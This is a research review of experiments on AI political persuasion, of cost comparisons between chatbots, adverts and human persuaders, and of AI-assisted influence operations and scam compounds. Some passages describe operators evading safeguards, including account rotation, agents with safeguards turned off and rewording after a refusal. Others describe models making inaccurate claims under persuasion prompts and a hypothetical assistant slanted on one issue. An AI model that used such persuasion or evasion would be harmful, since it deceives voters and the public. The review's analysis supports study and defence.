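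A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the average rating 11.8 points towards its side, compared with 10.5 points for the larger GPT-4.5 and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers believe that the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, so the later one was probably more persuasive because of additional training. Size mattered less, since ten times as much computing in training added only 1.6 points. Tuning a small open-weight model for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, so an operator can get much of the benefit without a leading model.

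Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points on average, much less than people worried about personalised propaganda might expect. Conversation added more, but reading a 200-word message still had about 71% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, and about 66% with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

These points describe an average rating. A 10-point shift can mean that many people moved slightly or that a few moved a lot, so it can't be converted directly into a number of people who changed their minds.

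The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. That instruction raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

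The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. An operator with good evidence therefore gains little by adding lies, though one with a weak case might gain more, because the model can invent arguments when there are no true ones left to use.

In the United States, chatbots changed people's minds less about presidential candidates than about policies. In a 2025 study in Nature, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in the two previous elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved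 likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

The American results fit the pattern Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaigning, which also works better on ballot measures than in presidential races. About a third of the American effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and no rival campaign competed for their attention during the conversation.

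### Contests with paid persuaders

Early comparisons of AI and human persuaders had mixed results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an online quiz with 1,242 participants. Human persuaders earned money for steering quiz takers towards an answer that was sometimes wrong, while quiz takers earned money for answering correctly. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader's answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong.

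Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. The result is also weak evidence about firmly held political views, since few people care much about their answer to a trivia question.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether GPT-4o, human persuaders or a page of text could move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. The experiment involved 838 Americans, and the human persuaders earned $1 if they succeeded. All three methods reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points.

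With fewer than 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. It also gave GPT-4o, the human persuaders and the readers the same list of arguments, so GPT-4o had little chance to benefit from knowing more. The success of the plain text matters for cost because a page of text adds no wage or inference costs once someone has written it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much tougher contest, with newer models and better opponents. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 typed conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues and spent about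 eight paid hours researching them, and the most persuasive could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Hourly pay before bonuses | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | 4.7 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | £24 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 points |
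| AI | – | About 13 points |

The canvassers earned more than four times as much per hour as the debaters and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they moved opinion slightly less. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but this coaching helped only a little. In the studies with the public and the debaters, no individual reliably did better than the AI's average.

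The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

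The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so a team with prepared answers might do better than these debaters did. An AI posing as a person would also look suspicious if it produced 294 words in a second, because no person types that fast. The slower, shorter version seemed more human to participants. It was no more persuasive than a well-trained debater, but it would still be much cheaper.

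Most of the effect was temporary. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but only by 1.5 points.

In another part of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

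### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Most campaigns try to persuade people with adverts because they can't afford to talk to everyone. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos of people in two experiments involving 10,417 participants. The first was about in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants. One group talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another watched a three-minute video in which a teacher supported the policy and described talented students who couldn't afford college.

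The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. On the tuition question alone, each method increased the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. The tuition results can give a cost per changed mind because they measure a share of people rather than an average rating.

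The second experiment was closer to a real campaign. It used adverts of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered in-state tuition, transgender people's use of public restrooms, and the minimum wage. The chatbot argued the conservative side on the minimum wage. The adverts and the chatbot increased the share of supporters by almost the same amount, and the adverts did slightly better on the five-point scale.

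The earlier comparison was a tie, but newer models were more persuasive than the human videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison in August 2025 with models from four companies. The chatbots increased support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was an estimated 5.9. That estimate is less reliable because a fault left the new video blank, and the researchers had to adjust a result from the earlier experiment instead.

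The improvement may not be due entirely to the models, because the chatbots also had different instructions and typically wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments. In a second round in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of four models, with an effect of 18.7 points, and Grok 4 was the least, with 11.8.

The British finding about facts and evidence seems to have held only partly in the second round. The same instruction to concentrate on information seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. Both rounds measured opinions only right after the conversation, so they don't show whether the newer chatbots' lead over adverts lasts.

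### What it costs to start a conversation

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part. To find out what an audience would cost a campaign, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. They assumed each conversation would have the same lasting 5-point effect as in their first experiment, so 20 conversations would change one mind.

| Method | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation, with inference | Cost per changed mind |
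|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same with a $1 reward | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

All three methods looked cheaper than online video adverts, at $100 per changed mind.

The conversation counts are generous, since they include anyone who typed at least one message. Only 73 of the 102 people who responded to the $1 offer typed a second one. If the other 29 didn't change their minds, the cost per changed mind rises from $53 to about $73.

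Chen and colleagues call the result a cost per vote, but they measured support for a tuition policy. Someone can change their mind about tuition and still vote for the same party, so an extra vote would presumably cost more. An operator who wants people to act may not learn much from measuring their attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that chatbots increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but that their effects on attitudes didn't predict their effects on behaviour. If people recruited through Meta responded as strongly, each extra signature would cost about $19.

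The chatbot's audience was also small. The advert with the $1 reward reached 8,253 people, and fewer than 1% of them typed two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change 57,000 minds. This would cost roughly $4 million if the price per conversation stayed the same. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and conversations with all of them would change only 5,500 minds.

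### The assumption that decides the comparison

For the $100 estimate, Chen and colleagues assumed that an advert keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest of the experts' estimates. They chose a low figure because field experiments often find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect, which they acknowledge may be too favourable to the chatbot.

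The experts' median estimate for adverts was 14%. The table below is a recalculation, not a result from the paper. It keeps the paper's prices and 5-point lasting effect but applies the same discount to both methods.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Video advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison uses the bottom row for the advert ($100) but the top row for the chatbot ($48 to $74). When both are discounted equally, the advert is always 48 to 74 times cheaper, because showing it to one person costs five cents and a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68.

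Reducing both effects by the same percentage is probably unfair to the chatbot, because a person who answers a chatbot is paying at least some attention, while a person waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking at something else. But even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper only if the advert keeps less than about 2% of its own. At the experts' median of 14%, the advert costs $7, much less than the chatbot.

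The chatbot is also likely to have a smaller effect on people recruited through Meta. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found signs that people on Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta. The 5-point effect comes from Prolific users, so the $74 estimate for Meta is probably too low.

However, $7 may be too low for adverts. It implies that a single showing persuades seven in every thousand people for at least five weeks. In the experiment that Simon and Altay cite, even hundreds of showings per voter had minimal effect. An advert about an unfamiliar policy may persuade more people than one about a presidential candidate, but its tenth showing surely persuades fewer than its first.

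The advert's price is uncertain too. The figure of $50 per thousand showings came from campaign professionals who had bought adverts before the 2024 election, while Google's data gave $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, an advert that keeps only 1% of its effect costs $5 to $16 per changed mind, still well below the chatbot's lowest cost.

Better models don't change this result much. The newer chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the human video on tuition. If their lasting effect were also 1.5 times as large, or 7.5 percentage points, the chatbot's cost would fall to $32 to $49 per changed mind. To match an advert's $7 per changed mind, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points, far more than any of these experiments found.

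Changing minds for many months would cost more. In the contest with human experts, about 14% of the AI's initial effect remained five to ten months later. If the tuition result faded as much, conversations bought through Meta would cost about $200 per mind still changed. The effect of the adverts may fade just as much, but there is no comparable figure for them.

For an operator who has to buy an audience, adverts are therefore probably a cheaper way to change minds than chatbots, unless the adverts' real effect is close to zero. If adverts are cheaper, AI would help more by improving them than by replacing them with a chatbot.

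### What a human conversation costs

Adverts are hard for a chatbot to beat on cost because they need no labour while they play. A human conversation takes someone's time, so replacing it with a chatbot should save much more. The next table, also a new calculation, assumes a 14-minute conversation, the typical length in the contest with human experts, and the same 5-point lasting effect for every persuader. A bought audience costs $3.63 per person, the advertising cost from the first Meta trial. The table converts the canvasser's pay at $1.30 to the pound.

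| Who holds the conversation | Labour or inference | Cost per changed mind, audience bought | Cost per changed mind, audience free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $0.05 | $74 | $1 |
| Troll-farm worker at $5.40 an hour | $1.26 | $98 | $25 |
| Worker at $20 an hour | $4.67 | $166 | $93 |
| Professional canvasser at £140 an hour | About $42 | About $920 | About $850 |

An operator paying troll-farm wages cuts its costs by 96% by switching to a chatbot if the audience is free. If it has to buy the audience, it saves only about a quarter, because the advertising costs nearly three times as much as the worker.

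The table uses the same effect size for people and AI, which favours the human persuaders. The professional canvassers were about half as persuasive as the AI, so adjusting for this would roughly double their cost per changed mind relative to the chatbot's. But a worker who types to three people at once would divide the labour cost per conversation by three.

Doorstep canvassing is more competitive than the table suggests, because the canvasser's wages pay for finding people as well as talking to them. Suppose a canvasser earns $20 an hour and has four real conversations in that time. Each conversation costs $5, not much more than the $3.68 for a chatbot conversation through Meta. The experiments also tested human persuaders only in typed conversation. A canvasser may be more persuasive face to face, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not apply to persuaders whom the audience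 already knows and trusts.

### When the audience is already there

Campaigns are looking for cheaper ways to start conversations with voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes platforms whose bots imitate a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. The platforms also record what each voter wants. One such firm, Convos, sends mass texts for campaigns, hoping to start conversations between voters and its AI. Its co-founder told Deseret News (2026) that voters can text the number back at any time during the campaign.

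The cost of each conversation would depend largely on the share of voters who reply. If each text cost a hypothetical two cents and one in a hundred got a reply, a conversation would cost $2 before inference, about the same as on Prolific. If one in ten got a reply, it would cost 20 cents. At that rate, and with the full 5-point effect, the chatbot would cost about $5 per changed mind and could compete with adverts.

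General-purpose assistants already have an audience. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, and these people come for their own reasons. If one of them is willing to discuss a policy, the only extra cost is inference. At five cents per conversation, changing one mind costs $1 with the full 5-point effect, or $7 if only 14% of the effect survives.

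Newer models may cost somewhat more because they write more. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, or roughly ten cents at the November 2026 price of the leading models. This excludes the cost of any hidden reasoning and of reprocessing earlier messages. At ten cents per conversation, a changed mind would cost about $2 at full effect.

At the 14% discount and five cents of inference, the assistant costs the same per changed mind as the video advert, because showing the advert also costs five cents. The newer models' greater persuasiveness would then be an advantage, no longer outweighed by the cost of recruiting people. If all 121 million daily users had one such conversation, about 850,000 would change their minds, for $6 million in inference. The Meta adverts would change 57,000 minds, even on much more favourable assumptions.

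This advantage belongs to whoever controls the assistant or can influence its answers, and an outside operator can't simply buy it. The calculation also assumes that every user is willing to have a full conversation about the policy. A request for a recipe gives the assistant no natural reason to bring up college tuition, and a two-sentence answer has no room for the dozens of claims that made the AI so persuasive in the contest with debaters.

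It is unclear whether daily use would make chatbots more or less persuasive. Chen and colleagues expect them to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. In the quiz, Claude became less persuasive over ten questions, and Liu and colleagues think people had noticed it was unreliable. But Claude was trying to mislead them on about half the questions. An assistant that gave honest help every day and misleading advice on one political issue would give its users far less reason to be suspicious.

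## What have influence operators done with AI so far?

Experiments measure how AI can affect people who agree to take part. To find out what it has done for real operators, researchers have to compare a campaign before and after it adopted AI, and they rarely get the chance. They were able to do so with DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website.

### One website before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with a staff of invented journalists. It helped spread the false story about Zelenskyy's yachts, and it needed a steady flow of ordinary news to make such stories look credible. Until 20 September 2023, it copied this news word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and replaced their names with its own. It then began publishing rewritten articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first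 carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch as a natural experiment. (Their paper, *Generative Propaganda*, has the same title as the study of influencers and political consultants cited earlier.) They collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, just before the BBC exposed it. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have shown an even larger increase.

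The likelier explanation for the increase is that DC Weekly had been short of suitable articles. Few outlets publish stories with exactly the slant the operators wanted, but a model could add that slant to an ordinary report. Notes that the model left in some articles mention a cynical tone towards NATO and a preference for Republicans. The operators also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. AI usually saves money by replacing a writer, which is a less likely explanation here because the site had hardly any writing to replace, and copying an article is at least as quick as having a model rewrite it. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time.

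The site's subject matter broadened too. The researchers used software to sort the articles into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article sticks to one topic and rises as it spreads over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which the paper describes as almost a doubling. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which isn't quite the same as the site covering more subjects. The wider range of sources is more direct evidence of breadth. In a separate test, the researchers found that the site published much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after they allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

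To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

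This was a fairly hard test for the model, because professional propagandists and partisan journalists wrote the older articles, rather than troll-farm staff. But with only ten articles from each period, the study could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. It also has no figures for how many people read the site. The study is good evidence that AI helped an operator publish more without an obvious loss of quality, but it cannot show whether the operator persuaded more people.

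### Thousands of articles and few readers

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, and several produced a great deal of content with very few people. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news websites from a single Claude account. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and some 320 accounts on X promoted them. The agency had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests that it was selling influence-as-a-service, meaning manipulation for any paying client. Many articles supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its dispute with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not establish who had paid for them.

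Rewriting 8,913 articles would take one person about five years of full-time work if each article took an hour. It would cost about $49,000 at $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's range for Russian trolls, and more with translators for 20 languages. At the prices Huang and colleagues measured for AI-written news articles, the same number would cost between $12 and $390.

Hardly anyone seems to have read the network's content. Anthropic found little engagement with most of it and rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience, but the network apparently had at least four months to find readers. The agency set up most of the X accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

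The operator in Bangladesh worked on a smaller scale. His program asked Claude for batches of Bengali text, each with 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. All of it favoured the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned this material into videos for rural supporters with limited literacy, and the operator noted that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences.

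He also rotated through 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid detection. If each account took as long to open as Musser assumed, opening all 29 would have cost about $200 at Russian wages, or 11 cents for each headline and story. That expense did not stop him, though it was probably more than he spent on computing for each one.

In nine case studies from November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika found much the same pattern. Operators using AI produced more content faster, but the quality was low and few real people read it. One Russian network, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites that year. A Chinese network called Falsos Amigos used AI to summarise articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, for supposedly independent websites, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

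Shadow Play, one of Graphika's cases, fits this pattern less well. By 2023, this set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels had published more than 4,500 AI-narrated videos and gained 120 million views, very roughly 27,000 per video. Graphika discounted the views because some videos had no comments and the comments on others looked fake. Operators can buy views, but real people also watch videos without commenting, so the true audience could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

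### Where the audiences came from

The operation in the Central African Republic reached real listeners because it had a radio station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, later used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts that seemed to come from local journalists. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic did not say how many people listened.

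Claude also did office work for the operation. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it advised the operator which employees to keep after he had scored their articles. This work counts as management in the cost formula, and the savings are easy to overlook because none of it appears in public. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, which Anthropic believes was meant to provoke the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

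A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of an account's audience on a post's reach. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently and one batch is a tiny sample, but wording is unlikely to explain why one tweet got 2,600 times as many views as another.

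Operators without followers can reach an audience by publishing in real news outlets. The same OpenAI report describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news websites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. The operation's own Facebook pages did badly, and the largest had about 3,000 followers. The operation still rated a low Category Four because established websites had published its articles.

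In October 2026 OpenAI described a more successful Russian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It was the first Category Five operation the company had disrupted, meaning that prominent people had repeated its material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In May 2024, none of the five operations that OpenAI had exposed scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

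Better AI doesn't seem to explain the rise. The operation with the highest rating was a fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and also to forge leaked documents. But much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who had no idea that they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI sees only what its own models produce, however, so the operators may have used other models without its knowledge.

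### AI in a large organisation

Some operators have added AI but kept a large staff. In late 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit reports on what he called "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators worked on influence in a single province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI, mostly open-weight models on their own computers, for translation, monitoring and writing. The user also recorded that his unit had published over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

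The staff did much that a model cannot do. According to the user, they put up posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI could confirm only part of this account, but some of the harassment it describes closely matches posts that investigators found online. Views and shares are a poor measure of such a campaign's success, because a threatening message can work even if only one person reads it. Several reports mentioned dissidents who had posted less or given up.

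Rybar's plans also relied on people for much of the work. Its user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for election interference in Africa that included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, about a twentieth of what Project Lakhta spent in 2016. A cheaper model would barely lower the cost of hiring agents and organising events. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the plans.

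### Campaigns run by AI agents

In most of these cases, people still ran the accounts. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, described campaigns in which AI agents ran them. Groups in Iran, China and Israel gave hundreds of agents access to social media, where the agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote posts and coordinated them. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, and the operators had usually turned off the safeguards.

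American officials and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts in the first half of 2026. One of the Israeli campaigns created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's national elections, some supporting and some opposing Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Unnamed sources attributed the campaign to a firm called IntelEye.

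The saving in labour could be large. The Internet Research Agency expected each worker to run ten Twitter accounts, so 2,000 accounts would have needed 200 people. Agents therefore reduce account and management costs, which cheaper writing does not. But nobody has published what these campaigns cost or how much human help the agents needed.

Officials called the campaigns crude, and the evidence that they reached many people is weak. Followers are cheap to buy, and the total of 80,000 may count the same person several times. Most of the account comes from anonymous officials, although Meta partly supported it in an August report that mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns using AI and called the experiments a "technically significant development". The campaigns are good evidence that agents can run every stage of an operation, but not that they can do it well.

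The table compares six operations. A dash means that the number is unknown.

| Operation | People involved | Output | Reach | What AI mainly did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's websites | One advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles | Category Two | Rewrote and translated articles | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Category Three | Wrote stories and image descriptions | Anthropic |
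| Central African radio | One coordinator and the station's staff | Daily broadcasts | Category Four | Drafted scripts and managed staff | Anthropic |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | 300 in one province | Over 50,000 posts by one unit | Under 0.3% of those posts passed 300 shares or comments | Translated, monitored and wrote | OpenAI |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | Russian operators and local researchers | – | Category Five | Wrote internal reports | Bot Mutiny |
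| Iranian agents | – | – | Nearly 80,000 followers | Opened and ran accounts | Frenkel and colleagues |

In these cases, how much content an operation produced had little to do with how many people it reached. The ratings are also less precise than they look. The man in Bangladesh scored higher than the French agency because his videos appeared on channels across three platforms, although Anthropic had no evidence that they spread any further.

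### What the sellers claim

Firms that sell influence have good reason to exaggerate what AI can do. Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that had built it with Claude and advertised it as "military-grade". The platform combined about a thousand fake X accounts with a fake news site and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard showed millions of views or likes for one senior official's account, but users could set how many artificial views each account should receive. A client who judged the service by that dashboard would be counting views that the seller had made up. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and found no evidence that it had reached real communities.

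Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe AI systems that collect data on people, profile them and write messages to suit each one. A consulting firm alleges that the company has links to the Chinese military. If the systems worked as described, they would be the most advanced known use of AI for influence. But when Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed the field in November 2025, they had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. The documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell than of what it had done.

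Selling influence can also be a sideline for an ordinary business. The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report used the same template for political tweets and for retail brands. OpenAI found a Russian operation that promoted a supposed African news outlet and also made advertisements for unlicensed gambling. A firm like this already has staff and accounts for its commercial clients, so a political campaign adds little to its fixed costs. AI also lowers the marginal cost, which may explain why such small firms can offer the service in many languages.

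Staff who report to a superior have a similar reason to exaggerate, and AI makes it easier to describe a campaign as a success, whether or not it was one. The Chinese user and the Russians behind the research centre in Latin America used ChatGPT to write or polish their progress reports, and much of what OpenAI knows about them comes from those reports.

### Which operations come to light

AI companies mostly see the operators they catch using their own models. They have no record of an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. ChatGPT refused when the Chinese user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and OpenAI learned of this only because he came back about two weeks later for help with the wording of a status report.

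The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so its report probably makes the average operator look more inventive than he is. Anthropic can't directly see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on other researchers and public evidence for that. When it stops an operation early, nobody can know how large the audience would have become.

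Investigators outside the companies often recognise AI content by its mistakes, such as a stray instruction or a garbled picture. Wack and colleagues dated DC Weekly's switch partly from notes that the model had left in articles. Investigators are more likely to miss carefully edited campaigns, so Graphika's conclusion that quality is low may partly reflect which campaigns are easy to find. The campaigns they miss are not necessarily more effective, though, because even a well-written article can't persuade anyone if the website has no readers.

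An operation may reach many people even if its own posts get little engagement. CopyCop's posts got little response, yet the French agency Viginum concluded that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both findings can be true if other people repeat the stories, as they did with Storm-1516. But people may share a story without believing it, and none of these case reports measured whether anyone changed their mind.

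A company's interests may affect which threats it emphasises. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (June 2026) described accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and criticise data centres. OpenAI needs more data centres, so it benefits if people associate that criticism with a foreign government. But it also reported finding no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity, and acknowledged that the campaign exploited concerns people already had. OpenAI rated a related campaign, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, as only Category One.

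### The American elections of 2024 and 2026

American intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, and Russia's was the most significant. The assessment is classified, and Matishak's sources were anonymous. It is also unclear what counted as success. An agency can rule out vote tampering much more easily than it can rule out that a fake video led some voters to change sides.

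Warnings before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were mostly about US defences against foreign influence. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the country's election-security system could adapt as fast as foreign capabilities were growing. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) used threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to describe how foreign tactics were changing.

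All three wrote before the vote, so their accounts are evidence of what people feared rather than of what happened. Some officials had also told the Times they worried about agents targeting American voters. Weaker cooperation could also make the outcome harder to judge, since officials and companies that share less information will probably detect fewer campaigns. A low count of known operations in 2026 would therefore be less reassuring than the same count in 2024.

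A full assessment may take a long time. The agencies finished their report on the 2024 election in 2025, and the declassified version of their report on the 2022 midterms is dated December 2023, thirteen months after the vote. To learn whether AI agents mattered in 2026, researchers would need a study like that of Eady and colleagues, which is possible only if someone surveyed voters before they saw the agents' posts.

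## What happens to scams and other one-to-one deception when conversation is cheap?

Scams built on long conversations take hours of work per victim, so labour is their main cost. AI can lower that cost far more than the cost of getting a post seen.

Romance-baiting is the clearest example. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, although that total probably includes money from other kinds of scam.

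### The compounds

Crime syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The rest included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. Managers threaten workers who miss their quotas and keep them in debt by overcharging them for basic amenities and, in one insider's case, billing for "breathing seaside air".

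The researchers divide the work into three stages: workers contact strangers (hook), win their trust (line), and then hand them over to senior staff who take the money (sinker). In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on the first two stages.

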